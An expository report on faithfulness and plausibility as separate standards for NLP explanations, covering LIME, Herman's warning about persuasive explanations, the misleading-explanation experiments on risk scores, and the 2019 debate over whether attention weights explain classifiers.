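# Faithfulness and plausibility as separate standards for evaluating explanations in NLP

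## What do faithfulness and plausibility mean?

In natural language processing (NLP), faithfulness and plausibility are two standards for judging an explanation of a model's output. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists them as separate dimensions of explanation quality and adds a third, utility, which is whether the explanation helps a user reach some goal.

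### Text classifiers and their explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. To build one, developers gather a large set of reviews that people have already labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs mostly match those labels. A modern neural network contains millions of these numbers or more, and nobody, including its developers, can tell by inspecting them why it labelled a particular review negative. An explanation should provide that reason.

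Three forms of explanation matter most in this report. A highlight selects words from the input and presents them as the ones that mattered to the output. For an input of *n* words, it can be written as a string of *n* zeros and ones. A heat-map gives each word a score, usually displayed as a darker or lighter shade, so it consists of *n* numbers. Keeping only the few highest-scoring words turns a heat-map into a highlight. A free-text explanation is one or more sentences of ordinary prose, and it can include facts that aren't in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example from a task where the label describes how two sentences relate. In one sentence a racing dog runs on a track, in the other it runs around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A highlight couldn't express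 this because the fact about where race tracks are isn't in either sentence.

Explanations also differ in how they are produced. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that wasn't designed to explain itself. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known method of this kind. To explain a classifier's prediction about a review, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The explanation consists of the weights on a handful of words. Because LIME doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier, it works on any classifier.

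The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. In a select-predict model, one component selects some of the words and a second predicts the label from those words alone, so the selected words serve as a highlight. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models simple or constrained enough to be their own explanation. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, it could replace that model.

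### The two definitions

Later papers often reuse the wording of Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretation" to mean an explanation, and they took both terms from earlier authors. They argue that even when a model's explanations are built in, the claim that it is "inherently interpretable" still has to be verified.

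Faithfulness, on this definition, is a relation between an explanation and a model, so a highlight would be just as faithful if nobody ever looked at it. Plausibility is a relation between an explanation and an audience, and it doesn't depend on the model. People usually know nothing about the model, but they can still find an explanation convincing.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with two extreme cases. In the first, the explanation of a prediction is a printout of all the model's internal numbers, which is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. In the second, a developer asks the audience which words they would have used to decide, then presents those words as the explanation of the model. This explanation is perfectly plausible but has no connection to the model.

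Plausibility depends on the audience, so a claim that an explanation is plausible is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where a lay reader may find an explanation full of technical terms convincing while a doctor spots the bad reasoning in it.

The definition of faithfulness has a different gap. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them, and they report that the field has no standard answer. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues still found no consistent formal definition. Sun, in 2026, calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an explanation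 often can't be completely faithful without being a complete description of the model, so an explanation short enough to read usually leaves something out.

### One review, four highlights

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary classifier, which is easier to reason about than a neural network because its behavior can be stipulated. It wrongly labels this invented film review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The cause is the word "Iran", which is associated with negative reviews in the data even more reliably than "disappointed" is, because people also write "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" flips the output to positive.

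They had a select-predict model in mind and used it to make a further argument, but an ordinary classifier with the same flaw is enough to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Suppose the classifier relies only on the word "Iran" in the review, and different explanation methods each highlight one word.

| The classifier relies on | The highlight shows | Faithful? | Plausible to an ordinary reader? |
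|---|---|---|---|
| "Iran" | "Iran" | yes | no |
| "Iran" | "disappointed" | no | yes |
| "Iran" | "about" | no | no |
| "disappointed" (after retraining) | "disappointed" | yes | yes |

The last row needs a different classifier because, with the original one, no highlight is both faithful and plausible to an ordinary reader. The only faithful highlight is "Iran", and an ordinary reader will think that a film's subject is a silly reason to call a review negative. If the developers retrain the classifier to rely on "disappointed", the highlight in the second row becomes faithful, although it looks the same on the screen. The original classifier's faithful highlight can also be plausible to a different reader. An engineer who has counted the training reviews and found that nearly all those mentioning Iran are negative will find "Iran" convincing as an account of what the program did.

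That engineer is explaining why the program output "negative", while the ordinary reader is explaining why the review is negative. "Disappointed" is a decent answer to the reader's question. People who judge an explanation without knowing the program can easily answer the reader's question instead of the engineer's, because it is the only one they can answer.

A faithful explanation of a bad model should therefore look implausible to someone who knows the subject. If a method produced only sensible-looking highlights for the Iran classifier, that would be evidence against the method's faithfulness. Faithful highlights that look odd are useful because they help people discover that the model is bad.

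Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a standard collection of newsgroup posts, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. This suggests that the classifier had learned patterns specific to that collection and would fail on other text.

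An odd-looking explanation doesn't establish that on its own, though. Lyu and colleagues note that an explanation may look wrong because the model really works in a way no person would, or because the explanation is unfaithful to a model that works fine. The newsgroup case is persuasive because the training data supports it independently of LIME. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so a classifier trained on them could easily have learned to use the word.

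### Correctness and readability

Neither property depends much on whether the prediction is correct. The Iran classifier gets the review wrong, and the highlight "Iran" is a faithful explanation of the error. After the retraining, the classifier still wrongly outputs "negative", and "disappointed" is a faithful explanation of that error. The newsgroup classifier's predictions were mostly correct, but the reasons for them were implausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that current language models can also make an incorrect prediction with a faithful explanation, and that a convincing explanation can fail to reflect what influenced the prediction.

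Whether an explanation's content is true is a separate question from whether the explanation is faithful or plausible. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) says that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. In the racing dog example, it's true that race tracks are not usually in people's yards, and that is a good reason to call the two sentences contradictory. But Lyu and colleagues report that a classifier given only the *second* sentence of each pair does decently on this task. Such a classifier might well output "contradiction" for the dog without receiving any input about a track. The sentence about race tracks would then be true, relevant and convincing, but it wouldn't describe what the classifier did.

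Readability is the property most easily confused with plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg list it as a separate aspect of quality. In the example, the one-word highlight on "Iran" is very easy to read but convinces hardly anyone. Wiegreffe and Marasović say that free-text explanations are generally more readable than highlights, but this is true whether or not the explanations are faithful. Some later definitions of plausibility include readability. Lyu and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that is "understandable and convincing" to its audience, and Sun's definition also includes being understandable. This matters when comparing plausibility scores from different papers, because the same person may answer "was this clear?" and "did this persuade you?" differently.

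### The judge and the risk score

Jacovi and Goldberg use an example from criminal justice to illustrate why the distinction matters. A judge sees a program's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the program reached its prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation.

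They argue this only briefly, but going through the combinations fills in the reasoning. An implausible explanation gives the judge a reason to question it, whether or not it is faithful. A plausible and faithful explanation lets the judge weigh the factors the program actually used. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on factors the program never used and sees no reason to question them. This also harms the defence, because a lawyer can't dispute the factor that raised the score if the explanation omits it.

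Checking that an explanation agrees with a program's predictions isn't enough to show that it describes how the program makes them. Rudin gives the example of recidivism models, most of which use age and criminal history but make no explicit use of race. All three are correlated in the data, so a rule that mentions only race could reproduce many of the predictions. The explanation "this person will be arrested because they are black" would then fit the outputs but misdescribe the computation. She suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts. Since the formula is a trade secret, she claims only that COMPAS *possibly* makes no use of race beyond those correlations.

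In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail model that used race and gender, then deliberately constructed explanations that matched nearly all its predictions without mentioning either. Most law students who saw the model itself said they would not trust it enough to deploy it, while most of those who saw an explanation that omitted race and gender said they would. With only 41 participants across four versions, the exact proportions mean little, but the gap was very wide.

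A newer experiment suggests that nobody even has to construct a false rule. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model that predicted failure in the bar exam for every Black man and success for everybody else. They showed 83 online participants different amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail about it, such as its overall accuracy and charts of the candidate's grades. The group with the most detail went along with the model's prediction 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other groups, and reported more trust in it than the group with the least. No participant worked out fully what the model was using. (The effect on judgements of fairness was weaker: out of four questions, only the one about race showed a reliable difference between groups.)

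None of these participants were judges, who might be harder to fool. But judges do take such scores into account. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports interviews with eight judges who work with a pretrial risk score. Several said they defer to the score in certain circumstances, and even some who said they concentrate on the details of the case often deferred to it.

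## Who first warned that human evaluation rewards persuasive explanations?

Bernease Herman argued in November 2017 that tests with human users could favour persuasive explanations over ones that describe the model accurately. Zachary Lipton had already published a shorter warning about plausible but misleading explanations, though he didn't connect it to asking users for their preferences until a later version. At the time, researchers used "interpretability" for several different things and had no agreed way to measure any of them.

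### Interpretability before Herman's paper

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that papers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. Sometimes they mean that it is transparent, so people can understand how it works. This might be because a person could work through all its calculations in a reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or because mathematicians can prove things about its training procedure. Other papers are about post-hoc explanations, which can be useful without revealing the mechanism. These ideas can conflict. For example, many researchers considered a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, more interpretable than a neural network, but Lipton pointed out that a linear model with enough inputs is also too big for anyone to work through.

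Lipton warned that developers who optimise post-hoc explanations to "placate subjective demands" may end up with "misleading but plausible explanations", whether or not they intend to. He added that people do the same thing when they attribute an admissions decision to "leadership" or "originality" and the real reason is racial or gender discrimination. He also wrote that when a program learns to explain another program's actions by imitating explanations from human players, its explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". Lipton contrasted faithful with plausible but defined neither word. He had written this by March 2017, eight months before Herman's paper.

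LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues also published in 2016, relies on a much simpler stand-in for interpretability. It chooses the explanation *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

*f* is the classifier, and *g* is the simple model that LIME fits to it. L is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs on altered copies of the text, each multiplied by a weight π for closeness to the original. A small L means that *g* gives nearly the same outputs as *f* on texts close to the original. Ω(*g*) measures complexity, "as opposed to interpretability". For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and to infinity if it uses more, so it is a word limit. This keeps an explanation short but doesn't measure whether anyone finds it convincing, since "about" and "disappointed" in the Iran example each count as one word.

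Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted to put evaluation on a firmer footing. They complained that researchers mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they distinguished three kinds of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of the explanations.
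- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people doing a simpler task. They might pick the better of two explanations, or try to predict the model's output from the input and an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores explanations by a formal proxy, such as how few inputs they mention.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that the proxies made most sense for types of model that researchers had already validated, for instance in experiments with people. Human judgement can therefore influence an evaluation that involves no people, because it helped to decide which proxy the researchers use.

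Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which doesn't require the explanation to be accurate. They also suggested that experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that "confirms facts they know" to a smaller, more opaque one. They offered this as one of several hypotheses about what different users need. Herman worried about what would happen if researchers used such preferences to decide which explanations are good.

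### Herman's argument

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two strategies for producing an explanation. A descriptive strategy aims for the highest fidelity, meaning the closest match to the model. A persuasive strategy gives up some fidelity to suit the reader's cognitive abilities and preferences.

A developer who deliberately simplifies an explanation for a particular audience knows that they are using a persuasive strategy. Herman was more concerned about developers who use one without knowing it, through what she calls implicit human cognitive bias. The argument goes roughly as follows:

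1. Researchers invent many explanation methods and test them on users.
2. Users give better ratings to explanations that match what they already expected.
3. Methods with good results get published, and the others mostly don't.
4. Published methods therefore tend to match users' expectations, even if none of their inventors wanted to persuade anybody.

Suppose ten research groups invent ten methods that have the same fidelity and differ only in how often their highlights agree with readers' guesses. If only the three with the best user ratings get published, the published methods will agree with readers' guesses more than the ten did on average. Someone who reads only the published papers will probably conclude that the field has become better at explaining models, even though fidelity hasn't changed.

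The bias can then spread to evaluations that don't involve people. Herman suspects that functional measures of interpretability correlate with users' cognitive function and preferences. If they do, researchers who optimise explanations for those measures will perpetuate the bias while believing their score is objective.

Herman was responding in particular to a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who imagined a large table with a row for each real-world task, a column for each explanation method, and a score in each cell for how well the method worked on the task. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Researchers could then use machine learning to look for hidden factors that predict the scores, and these would be candidates for what makes an explanation interpretable. But if people do better with explanations that fit their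 beliefs, or merely rate them more highly, that fit could turn out to be one of the factors. The analysis couldn't determine whether it makes explanations more informative or only more appealing.

Herman offers no experiment to support any of this, and she cites no studies where she appeals to what "studies have shown". Her paper describes how the field could go wrong. Showing that it did would require comparing the fidelity of methods that users liked with that of methods they didn't like.

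The argument is also much stronger for some user studies than for others. It is strongest when participants choose the explanation they think is better, because there is no right answer to check their choice against. Ribeiro and colleagues' study did have a right answer, because they deliberately trained a bad image classifier that called any animal on a snowy background a wolf and any other animal a husky. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

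In this study, the explanations made people trust the model less, which was the correct response. A method that pointed to the animals' ears and fur would have looked more sensible but done worse. The researchers could detect this because they had planted the flaw and knew the right answer, which they usually wouldn't know for an ordinary neural network.

### Two remedies

Herman proposes two research directions, both meant to separate the description of the model from the adjustments for the user while "retaining control over the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability".

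The first is to make description and persuasion separate tasks. Her example uses a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions it can use for one input. A researcher first builds a tree of depth 40 to describe the model as accurately as possible, then cuts it to depth 10 for the user. If every question has two possible answers, a tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 end points, while a tree of depth 40 could in theory have about a trillion. The researcher can run both trees on the same inputs to measure how much fidelity was lost in the cut, which isn't possible if a method produces only the short tree.

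This example is about length, though. A tree of depth 10 is easier to read than one of depth 40, but it might still test whether a film review mentions Iran, which an ordinary reader would find silly. Herman's idea of persuasion includes adjusting explanations to what users can take in as well as to what they would like to be told. Later authors mostly treat the first as readability and the second as plausibility.

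Herman's other remedy is to put "user conviction" into the formula as an explicit term. In LIME's notation, an objective of this kind could look like this:

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*) + λ · C(*g*, *u*)

The new term C(*g*, *u*) measures how far the explanation *g* falls short of convincing the user *u*, and λ sets the weight of this term. When λ is zero, the user's opinion has no effect. A larger λ allows a worse match to the model if the user finds the explanation more convincing.

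To illustrate what λ does, suppose that for the Iran classifier, the highlight "Iran" has a fidelity loss L of 0.05 and a conviction shortfall C of 0.9, while "disappointed" has an L of 0.60 and a C of 0.1. Both highlights are one word long, so Ω is the same for both and can be ignored.

| λ | Total for "Iran" | Total for "disappointed" | Highlight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | "Iran" |
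| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | "Iran" |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | "disappointed" |

The choice changes when λ is about 0.69. Above that value, the method shows the user a word that the classifier doesn't rely on, because the user likes it better. The formula doesn't prevent this, but anyone who can see λ can tell how much faithfulness the developer was willing to give up. There is no such value to check when the same preference enters through user studies and publication.

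Measuring C still requires asking users, who will disagree with one another. The formula also can't remove a bias that has already affected the other two terms, for example if researchers chose their complexity measure because users liked the results.

### Persuasive and plausible

Herman's terms "descriptive" and "persuasive" resemble faithfulness and plausibility, but they divide explanations differently. Herman's terms describe strategies, and a persuasive strategy gives up fidelity by definition. An explanation that gave up no fidelity would be descriptive, even if every user found it convincing. Plausibility and faithfulness are properties, and one explanation can have both, as the highlight "disappointed" did after the Iran classifier was retrained.

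The later terms are better for evaluation, because a researcher can measure each property without knowing what the developer was trying to do. Herman's terms are more useful for describing what developers do when the two properties conflict. (Whether they should ever choose persuasion is a separate dispute.)

Herman presented the paper at a symposium on interpretable machine learning at the NIPS conference in 2017. In October 2019 she withdrew it from arXiv. She wrote in a note there that she wasn't happy with "the writing and presentation of these ideas" and hoped to submit an extended version in 2020. She didn't say she had changed her mind about the argument. In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg still cited the paper, marked as withdrawn, as one of two sources for their definitions of plausibility and faithfulness.

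### Where the words came from

Herman's paper doesn't use the word "plausibility". Jacovi and Goldberg treat her term "persuasiveness" as a synonym, which omits the loss of fidelity she included in its meaning. They also list words that other researchers had used for faithfulness or something close to it, including "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy", "accountability" and "trustworthy". Other terms on their list, such as "transparency" and "robustness", refer only to related ideas. An explanation method is robust if small changes to the input don't change its explanations much, so a method that gave the same wrong explanation every time would be robust.

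Jacovi and Goldberg write in a footnote that, "to our knowledge", the term "faithful interpretability" was coined in 1985, citing Harrington, Morley and colleagues (1985), *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*. This is a book about mathematical logic, where "interpretation" has a technical meaning. A formal theory A interprets a theory B if B's statements can be translated into A's language so that every theorem of B becomes a theorem of A. The interpretation is faithful if, in addition, no other statement of B becomes a theorem of A.

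*The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (2018) credits Friedman with a theorem about when one theory interprets another faithfully, and cites a 1985 text by Smoryński that discusses it. Smoryński wrote several chapters of *Harvey Friedman's research on the foundations of mathematics*, so the phrase may well appear there in the logicians' sense. That sense concerns which statements a theory can prove and is unrelated to how a trained model reaches an output.

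Jacovi and Goldberg's reference list includes a more likely precursor, a 2015 paper by Carmona, Rocktäschel, Riedel and Singh with "faithful and descriptive representations" in its title. A year later, Singh co-wrote the LIME paper (Ribeiro et al., 2016), which used "faithful" and "fidelity" interchangeably.

Some authors still treat fidelity and faithfulness as the same thing. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. It lists "faithfulness correlation" among the measures of fidelity and describes the unfaithfulness in LIME's formula as the opposite of fidelity. This can cause confusion because the term L in LIME's formula compares only the outputs of the model *f* and the explanation *g*. An explanation like the race-only rule in Rudin's recidivism example could do well on L without being faithful.

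## How did the dispute over attention weights separate the two properties?

In 2019, NLP researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a classifier's output. Attention weights are numbers a neural network computes to weight its representations of the input words. The researchers disagreed partly about what an explanation should do. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights were faithful and concluded that they mostly weren't. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on whether people want a faithful explanation or a plausible one.

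### How attention works in a recurrent classifier

Most of the classifiers in this dispute process a text of *T* words in four steps:

1. An embedding table turns each word into a list of numbers, which is the same wherever the word appears.
2. A recurrent encoder goes through the words in order and computes another list of numbers for each one, called its hidden state, from the current word and the previous hidden state. The usual type, a bidirectional LSTM, does this once forwards and once backwards, so any word's hidden state can contain information about every other word.
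3. An attention layer computes a score for each hidden state and converts the scores into positive weights α₁, …, α_T that add up to 1.
4. An output layer computes the label from the weighted sum α₁*h*₁ + … + α_T*h*_T, where *h*₁ is the first word's hidden state, and so on.

Researchers displayed these weights as explanations. The weights suit this use because there is one per word, so they can be shown directly as a heat-map, and because they are part of the classifier's own computation, unlike LIME's weights. Jain and Wallace found that claims that attention explains a model's output were common in the literature, and one of them had made a similar claim himself. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested whether the words with high weights were responsible for the output.

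Each attention weight belongs to a hidden state, but the heat-map displays it on a word. In the Iran review, a recurrent encoder could carry information about "Iran" into the hidden state for "disappointed". If the attention layer gave that hidden state a high weight, the heat-map would shade "disappointed". Readers would find this explanation plausible, but the classifier would be relying on "Iran".

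### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the model's output. They tested this on text classification, question answering and labeling how two sentences relate.

They compared the weights with two other scores. A word's gradient score is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Its leave-one-out score is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

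On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, τ between attention weights and gradient scores averaged 0.37. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ averaged only 0.08 for one label and 0.13 for the other.

The gradient and leave-one-out scores could be wrong too, and Jain and Wallace didn't treat either as the truth. But the two generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the recurrent encoder mixing information between words.

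In the next experiment, they kept the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. One negative film review in their data ends with a complaint about "a waste of time". The heat map shaded "waste", and the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006.

They also searched for a specific alternative. For each text, an optimisation procedure looked for weights as different as possible from the original ones, on the condition that the classifier's output changed by no more than 0.01. (For question answering, they allowed 0.05.) They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

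JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the average of the two sets, and KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the sum of *p* · log(*p*/*q*) over the words. JSD is 0 if the two sets are identical and about 0.69 if they put their weight on entirely different words. If words holding half of the weight lose all of it to words that previously had none, JSD is about 0.35.

For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the "waste of time" review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be mainly responsible for the output, so the original heat-map is misleading.

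A clear exception was a classifier that detected diabetes from hospital records. Shuffling its attention weights on positive cases changed its output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspected this was because a few words in those records are very strong evidence of diabetes.

### Why the weights can matter so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain these results with some algebra. The output layer multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds a constant. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the score for the whole text is then

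α₁*s*₁ + … + α_T*s*_T

where *s*₁ is the score the text would get if all the weight were on the first word's hidden state. The weights can only affect the total if these individual scores differ. The numbers in this example are invented, and a negative score means a negative review:

| Individual scores for "what", "a", "waste" | Total with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
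|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −5 | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| −4, −4, −4 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

In the top row, only the hidden state for "waste" contains the negative information, so moving the weight changes the output. In the bottom row, the encoder has spread that information to all three hidden states, and every possible set of weights gives −4.

Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary recurrent classifiers can be close to the bottom row. On news articles, a single word's hidden state gave the correct label a probability of 0.887 on average. The average fell to 0.615 after they retrained the classifier with a penalty for hidden states that differ too much from the word's own embedding.

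The penalty also made the weights matter more. When equal weights replaced the trained ones on IMDb, the ordinary classifier lost 10.0 points of F1 and the penalised one lost 56.2. F1 is a score, here out of 100, that combines how many of the classifier's positive labels are right with how many of the true positives it finds. With their trained weights, the penalised classifier scored only 1.2 points below the ordinary one. So the insensitivity that Jain and Wallace found depends heavily on how the encoder is trained and isn't a necessary feature of attention.

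Tutek and Šnajder concluded that their penalty makes attention more faithful, but their definition of faithfulness is a problem. They say that a faithful measure should accurately represent the true reasoning behind the decision. They then try to clarify this by saying that faithful attention puts most of its weight on the words a human reader would judge relevant to the decision, which is much closer to plausibility. If the Iran classifier put all its attention weight on "Iran" and relied on that word alone, its attention would count as unfaithful under this definition.

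### Erasing the weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently of Jain and Wallace, tested attention by an easier standard. They asked only whether the weights identify the important hidden states, regardless of which words the information in those states came from.

They used an erasure test, which removes the parts of the input or computation that an explanation identifies as important and measures how the output changes. In their version, they set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the output layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened during training, and the output might have changed for that reason alone.

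Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, as expected if the weights were a faithful explanation. But in the vast majority of cases, removing it did not change the label. Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights from highest to lowest until the label changed. For comparison, they repeated this in an order based on gradients, which estimate how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight.

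If attention weights ranked the hidden states by importance, the gradient order shouldn't often have reached a different label sooner than the attention order. In all 16 of Serrano and Smith's models with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights are a noisy indicator of importance and that people shouldn't treat them as the justification for a decision.

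They also wrote that an interpretable model must offer explanations that make sense to people and represent the true reasons for its decisions. Their experiments tested only the second requirement, because they didn't involve any human judges.

### Two objections and four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing, but objected to the conclusions drawn from shuffling and replacing the attention weights, for two reasons.

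Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, so an experimenter can't treat them as an independent input. The attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and developers train it together with the layers that produce those states. Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained classifier would produce them.

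Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one, so finding another doesn't make it wrong. The average IMDb review in this data has 179 words, and the classifier reduces the 179 hidden states to a single number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights produce the same number.

This objection works better for hidden states than for words. The hidden states for "waste" and "was" may both contain enough information to call the review negative, so either could be a sufficient reason for the output. But a reader of the heat map sees the word "was", which on its own is not a reason to call anything negative.

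Jain and Wallace revised their paper after an early version of these arguments appeared in a blog post. In the revised version, they acknowledge that the attention layer might assign the alternative weights a low likelihood, and that one output may have several plausible explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests of their own. One was to train the classifier with all attention weights fixed at the same value, to find out whether it needs attention at all. On IMDb, F1 (now on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.879 with equal weights and 0.902 with ordinary attention. On one set of news articles, it was 0.960 and 0.964. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from the other tests. (These losses are much smaller than in Tutek and Šnajder's experiment because this classifier had equal weights throughout training and could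 adapt to them.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much the weights vary by chance, by training the same classifier eight times from different random starting points. The weights came out similar each time on SST, a set of single sentences labelled by sentiment. They varied a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights there.

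For the third test, they took the attention weights from the trained LSTM classifier and imposed them on a simpler model that processes each word without access to its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help this model. The table gives its F1 with different weights, including "adversarial" ones from a classifier trained to have different attention from the original.

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
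|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM classifier | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, and the adversarial ones did much worse on all but Anemia, where the task is to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the data, in which most examples are positive and tend to contain a few telling words, making the useful weights hard to replace. The adversarial weights were also more similar to the original ones on Anemia than on the other datasets.

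### Training a classifier to have different attention

The adversarial weights came from the fourth test, which was designed to meet the first objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new classifier *a* to imitate the original classifier *b* while using different attention weights. For each text, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

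TVD, the total variation distance, compares the outputs of the two classifiers. With two labels, it is the difference between the probabilities they give to "positive". The KL term measures how far the new attention weights are from the original ones. It is subtracted, so a bigger difference lowers the total, and λ sets how much that difference counts. When λ is zero, the new classifier only has to match the original's outputs. A larger λ favours different attention even if the outputs match less well. The new classifier must compute its attention weights from the text, using the same parameters for every review, so the weights cannot be chosen separately for each one.

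On IMDb with λ at 0.0008, the outputs differed by an average of only 0.014 and F1 was 0.906, but the average JSD between the two sets of weights was 0.405, as large as if 58% of the weight had moved to words that had none before. With λ at 0.001, JSD rose to 0.615, equivalent to moving 89% of the weight, and F1 was still 0.905.

This supports Jain and Wallace's main claim, because it shows that complete classifiers with nearly the same outputs can have very different heat-maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged this and said it should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation of a model. But they maintained that the search on individual texts had considerably exaggerated how easy it is to change the weights.

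On IMDb, the adversarial classifier with λ at 0.001 is as accurate as the original, but when its weights were imposed on the simple model in the third test, F1 was only 0.700. The adversarial classifier's encoder probably carries information about the review to whichever words get the high weights, and the simple model has no encoder that could do this.

Wiegreffe and Pinter took the third test as evidence that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the weights are faithful. The test shows that the highly weighted words are useful for predicting the label, and weights chosen by a careful human reader would probably be useful too. The test is evidence about why the review is negative, but the LSTM classifier may have labelled it negative for other reasons.

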